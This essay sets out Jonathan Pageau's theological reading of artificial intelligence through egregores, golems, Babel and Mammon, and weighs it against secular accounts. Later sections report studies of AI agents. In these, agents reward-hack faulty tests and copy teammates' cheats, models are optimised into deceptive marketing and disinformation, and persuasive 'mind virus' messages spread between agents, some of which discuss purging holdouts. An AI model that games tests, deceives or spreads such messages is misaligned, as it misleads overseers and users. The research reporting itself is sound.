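# Jonathan Pageau's reading of artificial intelligence through Babel and egregores

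## Who Jonathan Pageau is and how he reads the world through symbols

Jonathan Pageau (born 1975) is a French-Canadian icon carver, writer and public speaker in the Eastern Orthodox tradition. He studied painting and drawing at Concordia University in Montreal, gave up contemporary art, and later studied Orthodox theology and iconology at the Université de Sherbrooke. He has specialised in carved icons since 2003. He edits the *Orthodox Arts Journal*, founded the publishing house Symbolic World Press, and hosts The Symbolic World, a blog, podcast and YouTube channel about the patterns he finds in scripture, myth and current events. Much of his audience found him through the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Peterson opened the podcast transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI* by naming Pageau as one of the two people he most admires intellectually. Pageau's other regular conversation partner is John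 Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto. According to The Daily Wire's *Deeper Yet Into The Weeds* (2022), the three first sat down together in person for a recording released that August.

Since 2022 Pageau has also spoken often about artificial intelligence. He comes to it as a reader of old stories, among them the Tower of Babel, the speaking image in the Book of Revelation and the golem of Jewish legend, and he wants to know what purpose the machines serve and what is driving the people who build them. Nearly all of this is in conversations and lectures. The main ones are:

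- 28 June 2022: The Symbolic World's *Egregores, Mobs and Demons* (2022), with Vervaeke and the writer Jordan Hall.
- 8 July 2022: The Symbolic World's *Egregores, AI and the Golem* (2022), with Daniel Townhead and Kenneth Florence, two contributors to the blog.
- 23 November 2022: *AI: The Beast or Jerusalem?*, with Peterson and the chip engineer Jim Keller, in the listing of The Daily Wire (2022).
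- 2023: a conversation with the classical scholar Jacob Howland, which Mosaic's *Artificial Intelligence and Idolatry in the Garden of Eden* (2023) recommended in October.
- 9 March 2024: Pageau's *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a panel with Vervaeke and the philosopher D. C. Schindler.
- 18 December 2025: Pageau's *Artificial Intelligence, Possession, and Mental Illness* (2025), with the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist.
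- 20 March 2026: Pageau's *Technology, AI, and Cultural Memory* (2026), with the writer Mary Harrington.
- 18 April 2026: an interview on The IJK Podcast, in Kumar's *Jonathan Pageau on Symbolism, Meaning, Culture, and AI* (2026).
- Early May 2026: a lecture, released in July as Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Jonathan Pageau* (2026).
- June 2026: a keynote at the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship conference, in Video Highlight's *You’ll stop using ChatGPT after listening to this*.
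- 4 September 2026: Pageau's *Technological Madness* (2026), with Christian Roy, on the French thinker Jacques Ellul's theology of technology.

The July 2022 conversation and the 2024 panel contain the fullest accounts of how he thinks, and most of what follows comes from them.

### Many parts and one purpose

Pageau uses the word "symbol" in an older sense than the everyday one of a sign that stands for something else, as a dove stands for peace. The Greek verb behind the word means "to throw together", and for him symbolism is the way a shared purpose gathers many things into one meaningful whole. He likewise calls the contemporary world "diabolic", from the Greek verb for dividing. He thinks this gathering happens in reality and not only in literature, so he can ask the same questions about a company or a machine that he would ask about a chapter of Genesis.

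His plainest example is a car. During the 2024 panel, Schindler had argued that a living thing has a unity that comes before its parts. Pageau restated the idea, saying that unity "is given" and that nobody can make it, according to the transcript on the website Petersonsphere. Someone who builds a car gathers materials for a purpose. The purpose determines which pieces belong and how they fit, so the builder must have it before joining the first two pieces. No amount of glass and steel will produce the purpose. Pageau says the unity of a thing "comes from heaven in the sense that you can't make it".

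The word "heaven" there implies more than the car example shows. The car is good evidence that a purpose comes before the assembly of parts, and an engineer with no religious views could agree. But a car's purpose comes from people who want to travel, so the example is poor evidence that purposes come from anywhere above human beings. Pageau believes this larger claim too, but he holds it as a Christian.

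Pageau does think the parts contribute to the whole, but he rejects the idea that a heap of parts will become one thing by getting bigger. In *The Symbolic World vs Egregores, Part 1*, Townhead and Florence set out to describe the cosmology behind his work. On their account, which Townhead summarised for him in 2022, reality is a continuous hierarchy with its origin and purpose in God, so a *purely* emergent being, one that rises from its parts and depends on nothing higher, cannot really exist. Florence added that all three of them probably accepted emergence (from below) and emanation (from above) together.

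### The lion hunt and the basketball game

The argument becomes more contentious when Pageau moves from objects to groups. His first example is a hunt. People are in the same place, each going about their own business. Then a purpose appears, "as a revelation" in his phrase, and they become a group, moving as one to hunt a lion. Their roles follow from that purpose, because driving the animal or waiting with a spear makes sense only once there is a lion to catch.

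Pageau's point is that once the purpose of the hunt has appeared, all the hunters share it, it belongs to none of them in particular, and it organises what each one does. He could grant most of a sceptic's objection that the purpose came from the hunters themselves, because they were hungry or afraid for their cattle. Whether it also has a source beyond them is a separate question, which the hunt example leaves open, as the car example did.

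Unlike the hunters, the basketball players know what they are doing. Pageau told the panel that if he gets together with some friends to play, he knows what that body is and what it is moving towards. By "body" he means that the group relates to its purpose roughly as limbs relate to a person's intention. A shared origin unites a family, and when its members celebrate together, they celebrate coming from the same parents. So a group can get its unity from its purpose or from its origin, and in both cases, he says, the members receive that unity rather than create it.

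Pageau brought up the friends and the family to contrast them with AI. Developers are assembling what he called the most powerful body that has ever existed, and nobody can say what it is for. He asked, roughly, "What angel are we catching?" To him, building a body before knowing its purpose is the wrong order, and it leaves room for a purpose the builders never chose. This worry depends on his method, since someone who thinks that purposes simply emerge from sufficiently complicated parts has no particular reason to share it.

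### The same pattern at every size

Pageau finds this structure in a single person too. In the 2022 conversation, also transcribed on Petersonsphere, he described someone who wants to do many things and therefore does nothing, "colonized" by the rival possibilities. Without an ordering aim, a person is closer to a crowd than to someone who can act as one. At a larger scale, he pictured somebody who lives inside a family, honours parents and king, and worships Christ, with each loyalty nested in the next. He compared this to sayings, common in Eastern traditions, that the kingdom will do well if the king is well in his heart.

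Pageau told Vervaeke in 2024 that he tries to speak about agency and intelligence in a way that scales almost effortlessly from one level to the next, partly to avoid "woo" (loose mystical talk). Vervaeke and Schindler, who were both on the panel, disagreed about whether it scales at all. Vervaeke thought it did, because a human body is itself a society of billions of living cells, so there may be no difference in kind between how an organism holds together and how a society does. Schindler suspected that the unity of an organism is distinctive and that the unity of a culture is given in some other way. Pageau sided with Vervaeke on this, although a few minutes earlier he had sided with Schindler on whether unity can be made.

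Pageau's reading of AI depends on "the city wants" being more than a figure of speech. If Schindler is right, it may be only that, borrowed from the way we talk about creatures that really do want things.

### Why he says that groups act

If agency means purposeful behaviour, the basketball team already has some. It tries to score and adjusts when the other side changes tactics, and no one player does all of this. This is a mild claim, since the players chose the game and can go home when they like.

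Pageau's stronger cases are those in which the participants cannot leave. He told the panel that he understands the arms race as "the legs of an agency" running through society, something like a program that no individual can control. Each government has its own reasons to build weapons, but the arms race as a whole moves steadily in one direction, even when the people involved say they would prefer it to stop. His circle calls this transpersonal agency, meaning purposeful behaviour that belongs to a group, institution or culture and that no single member controls. The older Christian word is principality, a spiritual power that stands over a collective such as a city or a nation.

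One objection to Pageau is that game theory explains an arms race without any agent at the top: each side arms because it expects the other to. Schindler, who found Pageau's point compelling, described it as "game theory logic". Pageau can answer that this explains how an arms race moves, but not the fact that it moves as one. But a landslide also moves as one, and nobody says that it has a purpose. To show agency, he needs cases in which a collective pursues a goal flexibly, finding another way when one is blocked. Teams and companies plainly do this, but it is unclear whether an arms race does.

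Townhead and Florence raised a different difficulty in 2022. Christians ordinarily use "being" for creatures that have a point of view, such as a dog, a person or perhaps an angel. If there is nothing it is like to be a football team, Townhead and Florence doubted that "being" was the right word for it. Pageau replied by sorting collectives by how well they are ordered towards God. The disputed term "egregore", meaning a spirit that a group produces or feeds, comes in with the ill-ordered ones. His reply does not settle whether collectives have experience. It may not have to, since something could behave purposefully and feel nothing, but this means that his argument from purpose supports only collective agency, and he would need another argument for collective minds.

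### Existing only in Christ

Pageau is wary of turning this into a long catalogue of spirits, with one for each team and committee. He joked about pagan systems that have a god of the door, then a god of the handle, a god of the hinge and a god of the pin in the hinge. He allowed that there is some glimmer of perception in this, because a hinge does have a purpose, but he thinks it dangerous to pay much attention to these little beings.

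His alternative comes from Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop and theologian whom he counts among the saints who have taught him most. Paraphrasing Gregory's *Life of Moses*, Pageau said that things that suppose they have their being from themselves are non-being, and that things rooted in God have true being. For Pageau, being rooted in God means being rooted in the incarnation, the Christian teaching that God became human in Christ. On this view, a thing is more real the more it is open to the purpose above it, and the chain of purposes ends in Christ.

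The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, whom Podm8 lists as a guest on the podcast in June 2022, had asked Pageau whether the angel of China exists before China does and continues once China is gone. Pageau thought this was the wrong way to see it. He said that people bind themselves together at many levels, from something as stable as the Roman Empire to something as unstable as coffee with two friends, and that all of these have a certain amount of existence. He said the angel of China exists "to the extent that it exists in Christ".

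Pageau applied the rule to his own work when a guest asked about the principality of The Symbolic World, his podcast and its following. He answered that the project is real insofar as it is gathered into Christ, but has a demonic side and becomes unstable or parasitic insofar as it seeks attention for itself. This is probably his clearest statement of what the doctrine is for. It lets him judge a group by whether it serves something higher than its own continuation.

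Pageau also draws on Maximus the Confessor and on his own brother, Matthieu Pageau. His remark that all the *logoi* (the inner principles or purposes of things) are ultimately the incarnation is close to the teaching of Maximus, the seventh-century monk whose name he took at baptism. Matthieu wrote *The Language of Creation*, a book on symbolic patterns in Genesis, which the notes to the 2022 episode recommend. Townhead said the brothers' followers would recognise the idea of "giving body" to higher beings. The car and the lion hunt illustrate the same idea, in which a purpose comes from above and people and materials supply the body.

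### Spirits, or patterns of motivation

Pageau is an Orthodox Christian and talks openly about angels, demons and principalities. In 2022 he remarked that agency above the human level does not surprise religious thinkers. He thought that people who come out of materialism can increasingly see such agency but struggle to find words for it.

At the 2024 panel, Pageau warned that the makers of AI are trying to manifest gods without knowing what they are doing, and admitted that this would sound "freaky" to secular people. He said those who dislike the word "gods" can think of "motivations and patterns of intelligence that have been around for 100,000 years". These patterns run through societies and are built into language. His example was human sacrifice, which appears across civilisations. Making scapegoats seems to be part of how groups form an identity, and most people who take part do so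 without knowing it. Even people who don't believe in gods can see that the behaviour recurs, that it has a definite shape, and that its participants did not design it.

Vervaeke has worked on the same translation from the other side. He and Pageau recorded two conversations titled *Angels in Scientific Terms*. His own terms for the subject are "collective intelligence" and "distributed cognition", thinking spread over many people and their tools.

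Much of what one would observe is the same under either wording. A society can do what none of its members intended, and a powerful new technology can amplify motives that its makers have not noticed. The wordings differ on Kastrup's question. If the angel of China is a pattern of motivation, it lasts only as long as there are people, books and habits to carry it, but if it is a spirit in the traditional sense, it need not depend on them. Pageau's answer does not fit either wording neatly, because he would neither grant the angel an independent existence nor reduce it to the Chinese.

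The secular wording also leaves out Pageau's standard for telling a healthy collective from a parasitic one, which is participation in Christ. A listener who accepts only the patterns of motivation can agree with him that an arms race or a scapegoating mob has a logic of its own, but has no reason to accept that standard. The listener would need another account of what a group ought to serve, and Pageau does not supply one.

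## Egregores, golems and the agency Pageau sees behind AI

Writers on collective spirits often call them egregores, a word Pageau at first dismissed. Townhead and Florence wrote their two articles partly to find out what he was dismissing.

"Egregore" comes from the Greek for "wakeful", and it first meant the Watchers of the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text that most Bibles leave out. The Watchers are angels who rebel against God, father giants with human women and teach people the technical arts. As Townhead and Florence tell the story, the English magicians John Dee and Edward Kelley went looking for this book in the late sixteenth century, when people in the West thought it was lost. They questioned spirits they took for good angels, one of which promised them the text. The book reached Western Europe in the eighteenth century, and in the nineteenth, occultists borrowed the word "egregore"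 to mean a spirit that a magical society created as its servant and as an expression of its will.

In the twentieth century, esoteric writers began to compare these spirits with the mass movements of the time, especially Nazism and Communism. The word "egregore" came to mean something that a crowd produces unintentionally. Internet commentators have since adopted this meaning. BJ Campbell applies the word to online groups whose moral rules keep changing without any member deciding to change them.

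Pageau objects to this later meaning. He argues that people alone do not explain a higher being, just as cells alone do not explain a person. As the previous section described, his cosmology does not allow for a spirit that merely emerges. In it, destructive collectives also need a principle from above, and Townhead and Florence gather from his talk on Enoch that the rebel angels supply it.

Townhead and Florence found some support in an old quotation. Valentin Tomberg, a Christian esotericist who believed that people create egregores, had quoted a Tibetan lama's warning that the "children of our mind" may escape our control. Tomberg left out the lama's illustration, in which fish never come near a dry plot of land but will swim in if you dig a pond there and cut a channel to the river. Townhead and Florence take the fish to be spirits that already exist, and the channel to be what people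 do to let them in.

This evidence is thin. It shows that Tomberg quoted selectively. But Mark Stavish's book *Egregores*, where Townhead and Florence found the missing lines, also reports a Tibetan belief that gods gain a kind of reality from their worshippers' thoughts. Anyone who thinks that groups make their own spirits could quote that passage instead.

### Aligned, parasitic and headless

In *The Symbolic World vs Egregores, Part 2*, Townhead and Florence raised a harder problem, using the New York Stock Exchange as an example. If the spirit behind it is Mammon, the biblical name for wealth as a master, then Mammon is presumably behind the London exchange too, yet the two exchanges have separate identities and sometimes conflicting aims. If each exchange has its own spirit instead, new spirits must form in heaven whenever somebody opens an exchange, which brings back emergence at the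 level of spirits.

Their solution was to call some human structures "headless". Several spirits, good and bad, may influence such a structure without any being in charge, and its single identity is only a name people have given it. They proposed reserving the word "egregore" for these structures.

Pageau said the criticism had forced him to think more clearly, and he answered by sorting collectives into three kinds. An aligned being accepts its place within higher goods, as a family can within a kingdom. A parasitic being treats a lesser good as if it were the highest and drains whatever it belongs to. He said addictions work this way, as does an official who uses a bureaucracy's resources for private ends. A headless being is a loose association with hardly any purpose. He thinks this disorder is why artists paint demons as chimeras, with parts from different animals.

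His main example was Facebook, which in his view serves Mammon. At first people were delighted to find relatives and old schoolfriends on it. Some fifteen years later they had what he called "weird parasitic processes", with small communities narrowing into their own odd ideas. He compared this to the genie who grants exactly what you wished for, along with everything you failed to think of. At the 2024 panel he said that the company needed people to stay and see advertisements, and that rage turned out to keep them there, though even the staff had not understood what they were subjecting people to.

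The part about advertising is an ordinary claim about incentives, and a secular reader could accept it. The classification into three kinds is less secure. Townhead and Florence gave social networks as an example of headless structures, while Pageau called Facebook parasitic. Both descriptions seem fair, since the company has a definite purpose and the crowd using it does not. The three kinds may work better as aspects that one collective can combine. Pageau came close to this view when he said that anything with agency can have one side that moves upward and another that wants to exist for itself.

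### Golem or egregore

Townhead then asked whether "golem" might be a useful word for these things, and Pageau agreed that it was probably better. In the legend, a rabbi of Prague uses practical Kabbalah to make a protector for the city. Often the golem gets out of control, and the rabbi must remove the divine name that animates it. Pageau said that a group of people sat down and programmed Facebook, so it did not emerge. By the same reasoning, he thought a golem was perhaps "a better image for AI". So although he began by speaking of egregores, he does not simply hold that AI is one.

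A golem has a maker who knows how to stop it and whom others can hold responsible, but nobody is in that position with an egregore. AI seems to fall between the two. Companies build it on purpose, but as Vervaeke pointed out in 2024, engineers no longer program its abilities directly, and the systems largely organise themselves during training. AI also has many competing makers rather than one.

The conversation took place just after Google had suspended an engineer who believed that its experimental chatbot, LaMDA, was conscious. Pageau had read the published transcript and found it "so perfect in terms of symbolism". By his account, LaMDA described itself as a ball of glowing light and told a story in which it saved the other animals from a creature wearing human skin. Pageau thought this reflected the modern feeling that there are too many people and that they are ruining the planet, and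 he supposed that the system had absorbed this feeling from its training data.

Pageau said nobody knew whether the agency had a place in the real hierarchy of beings or was "just a projection of our own collective will", and he found the transcript frightening in either case. But his own explanation accounts for the story without a being, since a program that learns from human writing will repeat human fears. One of his guests noticed that people were calling the program conscious while its prose was still mediocre, which also supports an explanation without a being.

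Pageau was sometimes cautious about seeing agency behind AI. Users of a new image generator had typed made-up words and got pictures of demons. He tried "Krampus", the name of a horned figure from Alpine folklore, and got a similar demon. He concluded that the program was probably matching the made-up words to the nearest real ones, though he said he did not know.

### Mammon and the race to build AI

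By 2024 Pageau was focusing less on the machine than on the motives of the people making it. In the panel transcript on Petersonsphere, he argued that the agency acting on society includes the drive to build AI, and that AI may be "hiding mammon". AI needs enormous investment, and each company hurries to deploy it because it fears coming last. He thought this made warnings about AI's dangers useless. His example was Elon Musk, who had called AI the most dangerous thing in the world and then started building his own chatbot, Grok.

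A small game shows how this can happen without anyone wanting it. Two firms each choose to race or slow down. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the firm that gets it.

| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down together.

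The best-known secular account of such traps is "Meditations on Moloch", which the blogger Scott Alexander published in July 2014. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. The AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, illustrates the idea with scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications. They would all gain if they stopped together, but anyone who stops alone will soon lose their place to a scientist who carries on. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists. He writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, that picturing such a system as an agent makes it plain how far it is from being one. Pageau uses much the same picture to argue that such systems do have agency.

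Some experimental evidence suggests that competition pushes AI in a bad direction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exact figures may not carry over to real markets because the audiences were simulated, but the experiment reproduces what Pageau says about Facebook, that designers who reward attention also get things they never asked for.

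Vervaeke agreed that "Molochian" forces were at work, but he objected when Pageau said that the warnings reached nobody. He said that people inside the AI companies were listening to him and trying to persuade their colleagues. He thought their chance of success was clearly above zero, though he did not think success likely. He also expected financial incentives to start countering the Molochian forces, because as the systems grow more powerful, their failures would cost investors millions, and companies would then want machines that can correct themselves.

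In terms of the table, Vervaeke predicts that the payoff from racing will fall. If failures take more than one point from each racing firm, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. This is an answer to the claim that no one can control the race, because a law or a liability rule could also change the payoffs. But it works only for failures whose losses fall on the company. In El and Zou's simulations, deception came with higher sales, and a firm in that position has little financial reason to correct it.

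### Training as divination

Pageau's other argument at the panel compared training language models to ancient divination, which he cautioned he did not fully understand. As he described it, people threw objects or looked at nearly random arrangements, then judged which results meant something. He believes this gave them access to patterns of intelligence that run through human behaviour and language. In his account of training, the model produces random connections, people judge them, and after many rounds the system gives access to the same sort of patterns.

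Pageau's account describes only part of how a language model is trained. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then use human ratings to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. The output is already highly ordered before anyone rates it, which weakens his comparison with casting lots. But that order comes from human language, which is where Pageau says the patterns are, so his worry about hidden motives mostly stands.

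He also compared the models to gematria, the rabbinical practice of giving letters numerical values and looking for connections in scripture that are not apparent on the surface of the text. The reader calculates a possible link and then has to decide whether it means anything. Pageau had used ChatGPT in this way and found it quite good at spotting symbolic analogies. He said that someone without the relevant insight would get only gibberish from it.

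Pageau fears that people may not recognise what comes through AI. He recalled Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, released in 2023, which briefly behaved like a paranoid, "psychotic" ex before its makers put the right constraints around it. He called that an easy case, because everyone knows what such a person is like. Other patterns might spread through a society before anyone identified them. "We'll catch something without knowing what we're catching", he warned, and his later question about what angel we are catching came from the same fear.

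Bing is good evidence that a model can act out a human pattern its makers did not choose, but weaker evidence that a model can act out patterns nobody can recognise, since users spotted this one almost at once.

Vervaeke thought the argument was strong and said that he was "pouring gasoline on Jonathan's fire". He noted that these systems predict what people collectively would say, and that nobody fully knows how people have built their sense of what matters into language. But he cited Peter Struck's work on divination to show that ancient cultures had faced a similar problem. The Greeks condemned sorcery but cultivated divination with reverence and care. The difference, as Schindler understood it, is that a sorcerer tries to make higher powers serve human ends and becomes their tool, while a diviner tries to receive something and be changed by it. Vervaeke concluded that people can learn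 to handle such powers well. He added that the teachings of the Buddha, Plato and Jesus are in human language too, so a model could pick up good patterns as well as monstrous ones.

The Greek example shows that a society can draw this line, but it is less clear that a company selling a product could. Most people use AI to get something done, which by Schindler's definition puts them nearer to the sorcerers.

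### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Pageau offered secular listeners a version of his view in which patterns run through a group without its members choosing them. Researchers can now test this with groups of AI agents (models that use tools and work with little supervision). Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules barred agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

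When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the record marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

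This supports part of what Pageau says. The same model behaved very differently alone and in a team, so a developer who tests one agent at a time could miss the problem. But the study shows a behaviour spreading among agents, and nothing in it points to a spirit. Vaid proposes two ordinary causes. The instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and the word "accepted" works as permission to cheat. The teammate's code shows how. Cheating began even in teams whose record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to that sentence in the instructions.

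The cheating also spread less readily in some cases. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

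In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a closer parallel to an egregore. They bred messages that persuade one AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on to the next. In some chains the original idea faded but the agents kept trying to pass something on, which is very like Pageau's parasitic being. The successful messages also tended to share a style, with much talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they carried. Yet a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, and they found no very successful case on a real social network for AI agents.

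### How to tell an egregore from a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, each round of behaviour makes the next more likely, whereas an agent finds another way when the old one fails. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

One could apply this to a whole group by blocking the route by which a team of AI agents cheats. If the cheating dies out, a feedback loop is enough to explain it. If the team reaches the same result by a new route, and no single member planned it, there is a case for collective agency. In Vaid's teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning in the chat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% still cheated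 after a warning, but they kept using the old trick rather than finding a new one.

Some of the agents in the mind virus experiments came closer to passing, because they discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who would not join. But the researchers had given the first agent its drive to spread the idea, so the purpose is known to have come from people.

A group might also be more than a collection of individuals without having a purpose of its own. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to each other and were told only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl tested whether the agents' guesses, considered together, predicted the group's next move better than individual guesses did, then shuffled the data to rule out coincidence. Agents that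 were given distinct personas and told to think about what the others might do settled into complementary roles. They became an integrated collective, but their goal came from the rules of the game.

Even a group that passed every test of this kind would have shown only functional agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses that term for what a system can do, whether or not it experiences anything.

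The lama's fish are harder to test for. If a spirit exists before the group that gives it a body, the same pattern should appear in groups that have had no contact with each other. The shared style of the mind viruses looks a little like this, but the models behind them were trained on much the same human writing, and a language model helped breed the messages. A fair test would need models trained without any text about consciousness or resonance. If the style did not appear, Pageau could still say that the spirit had lacked a body, since he believes such beings act through language and institutions.

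## Babel, the speaking image of the beast and the heavenly city

Townhead and Florence had also compared structures like the New York Stock Exchange and the big social networks to the Tower of Babel. When Townhead told Pageau this in July 2022, Pageau thought it was a good example and developed it.

The story takes up nine verses of Genesis 11. Everyone on earth speaks one language. A group of people settle on a plain called Shinar, bake bricks, and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves, and they are afraid of being scattered over the earth. God comes down to look, confuses their speech and scatters them anyway, and they abandon the city.

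In the transcript on Petersonsphere, Pageau says the builders of Babel were "trying to basically contain all being within their structure". He sees the tower as a parasitic being in the form of a structure. Because it serves no higher good, it becomes rigid, and what its makers left out returns later as side effects, as happened at Facebook. He links this to the number 666 in the Book of Revelation and to "the problem of perfect systems", meaning the wish to contain a thing completely by naming it.

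Pageau does not object to structure itself, but he thinks a healthy order leaves room for some messiness. He pointed to the Orthodox liturgy, where the book clearly sets out what should happen and the actual service is always a bit messy.

Economists call part of this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Genesis supports Pageau's reading only in part. The builders want a name "for ourselves", which fits his view that they serve nothing higher. But in Genesis, God stops the work because he expects it to succeed, and remarks that nothing these people plan will now be impossible for them. Pageau instead treats the tower's failure as a natural consequence of its rigidity. Someone who accepts his version might expect an AI Babel to break down by itself sooner or later, but the Genesis story gives no reason to expect that.

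### Other readings of the tower

Pope Leo XIV also used Babel in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026. He presented AI as a choice between building another tower and rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem with Nehemiah, the official who led that work after the Jewish exile in Babylon. Polonetsky and Tene (2026) answered with Jewish readings in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*. In *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval retelling of the Bible, the tower is so high that carrying a brick to the top takes a year. The builders sit down and weep when a brick falls, but nobody pauses when a worker falls to his death. The medieval commentator Nachmanides thought the builders were reversing God's original blessing to spread out and fill the earth.

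In *The Dignity of Difference*, Jonathan Sacks, a former Chief Rabbi in Britain, read the Babel story as the Bible's first critique of empire. The builders tried to impose one order and one language on people who were meant to differ. In Polonetsky and Tene's account, this reading makes the scattering more a correction than a punishment.

Sacks and Pageau therefore disagree about what was wrong with the tower. If a single AI system served the whole world and the people running it sincerely wanted the common good, Sacks's followers should still object, because one order would have replaced many. Pageau's followers could accept the system in principle, as long as it stayed subordinate to something higher. If fifty companies in twenty countries were instead building AI purely for money, Sacks's followers would have less to object to, but Pageau's would see all fifty as serving Mammon.

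The same chapter can also support opposite policies. Polonetsky and Tene use it to argue against a single global framework for AI, preferring that many countries make different rules. But someone worried about the race between AI companies could point to the end of the story, where the builders no longer understand each other and cannot cooperate, and argue for more common language, perhaps through a treaty. Genesis 11 cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on whether competing developers cut corners and whether anyone could restrain a single authority that went wrong.

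Old warnings also aren't much help in estimating how often technology goes wrong, because storytellers had little reason to preserve tales about technology that worked. In the conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Jim Keller agreed that stories about unlimited wishes almost always end in ruin, but he also noted that people now live longer than they did in the Middle Ages and that more of their children survive.

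The story offers good questions to ask about a project. The one about the bricks is especially practical, because anyone can compare how a company responds when its product hurts somebody with how it responds when the product loses money.

### Whom does AI serve?

Pageau returned to Babel in his lecture "Whom Does AI Serve? Sacrifice in a Digital Age". He spoke after McGilchrist at a Savannah symposium that Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026) dates to 9 May. According to Ralston College, he drew on the stories of Prometheus's theft of fire, the Holy Grail, Moloch and Babel. He argued that the questions AI raises go well beyond what the technology can do, to the ends people direct it towards, what they sacrifice on the way, and what their inventions reveal about them.

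His title adapts a question from the Grail legend. In Chrétien de Troyes's twelfth-century version, the young knight Perceval sees the Grail carried past him at dinner and is too polite to ask whom it serves. Had he asked, he would have healed his host, the wounded king. Pageau used the legend again in his June keynote. In Video Highlight's summary, the Grail stands for abundance and the Holy Lance for power, and technology gives people both. The knights fail when they hunt for the object and forget to ask the question.

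The Pope has since asked a similar question. In a speech on 30 October 2026, quoted in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026), he said the decisive question about AI is "What purpose should it serve?" and criticised those who treat its development merely as a race to be won. Pageau asks instead whom AI actually serves. A company can answer the Pope with a mission statement, but to answer Pageau it would have to say who benefits, and he would then ask whom those people serve.

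"Sacrifice" can simply be a strong word for giving something up. According to the same summary, Pageau said in the keynote that fear of falling behind China pushes societies to give up jobs and mental health. An economist could call that a bad tradeoff without referring to Moloch.

At the 2024 panel, however, Pageau had meant actual killing, which he gave as an example of a pattern that language carries without people noticing. In the transcript on Petersonsphere, he says that the ancient gods wanted blood, and that people believed they had to kill victims on the pyramid for their civilisation to continue. He thinks the Christian story is a way of dealing with this pattern, but that people fall back into it very fast, as they did in the Second World War. If people hand their decisions to a system built out of language, it could choose scapegoats without anyone realising.

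Researchers could test that last step without believing in any gods. Suppose a firm asks a language model why a product failed. Much human writing about failure ends by blaming someone, so the model's answer may too, even when the cause was bad luck. Researchers could give the model the same facts many times, changing only which team member is the newcomer or the foreigner, and count how often its answers blame that person.

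In reply, Vervaeke brought up the Buddha, Plato and Jesus, who he thinks undermined the logic of sacrifice. He called such influences "implicit counteractors, maybe angels", but he did not expect them to work automatically, because somebody has to get those teachings into the training data and he said nobody was doing so at the time. He also speculated that the machines might start sacrificing themselves, in which case investors would stop paying for them. Pageau answered, "they won't sacrifice themselves, they'll sacrifice us", because a scapegoat is usually somebody else. Vervaeke replied that nations had sacrificed their own populations too in the Second World War.

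Schindler then brought up René Girard, the French theorist who argued that communities make peace by uniting against a victim. He suggested that language might contain both this violent kind of sacrifice and the generous kind, in which people give themselves up for others. If so, the presence of scapegoating in the data is weak evidence of what a given model will do. Developers' choices in training matter more, and developers can examine the results.

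### The image that speaks and the city that comes down

In November 2022, Pageau described two scenes from Revelation to Keller and Peterson. In the first, a dragon falls from heaven and makes a beast, the beast makes an image of itself, and the image speaks. People are so mesmerised that they worship the beast. His version shortens Revelation 13, which has two beasts. The dragon gives its power to the first beast, and the second persuades people to make an image of the first, then gives the image breath so that it can talk.

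In both versions, the voice belongs to someone other than the image. "There's a secret person controlling it", Pageau said. He had said something similar about LaMDA that summer, when he predicted that real power would go to whoever controlled AI. One of his guests in that conversation thought people would always sense something slightly off about such a puppet. Pageau suspected that they might worship it for that reason, since an encounter with the sacred also feels strange.

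This is an unusually apt picture of a chatbot. The company behind a chatbot gives it instructions that users normally don't see, and trains it to prefer some answers to others. But a puppet does only what the puppeteer wants, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot plainly did things Microsoft didn't want.

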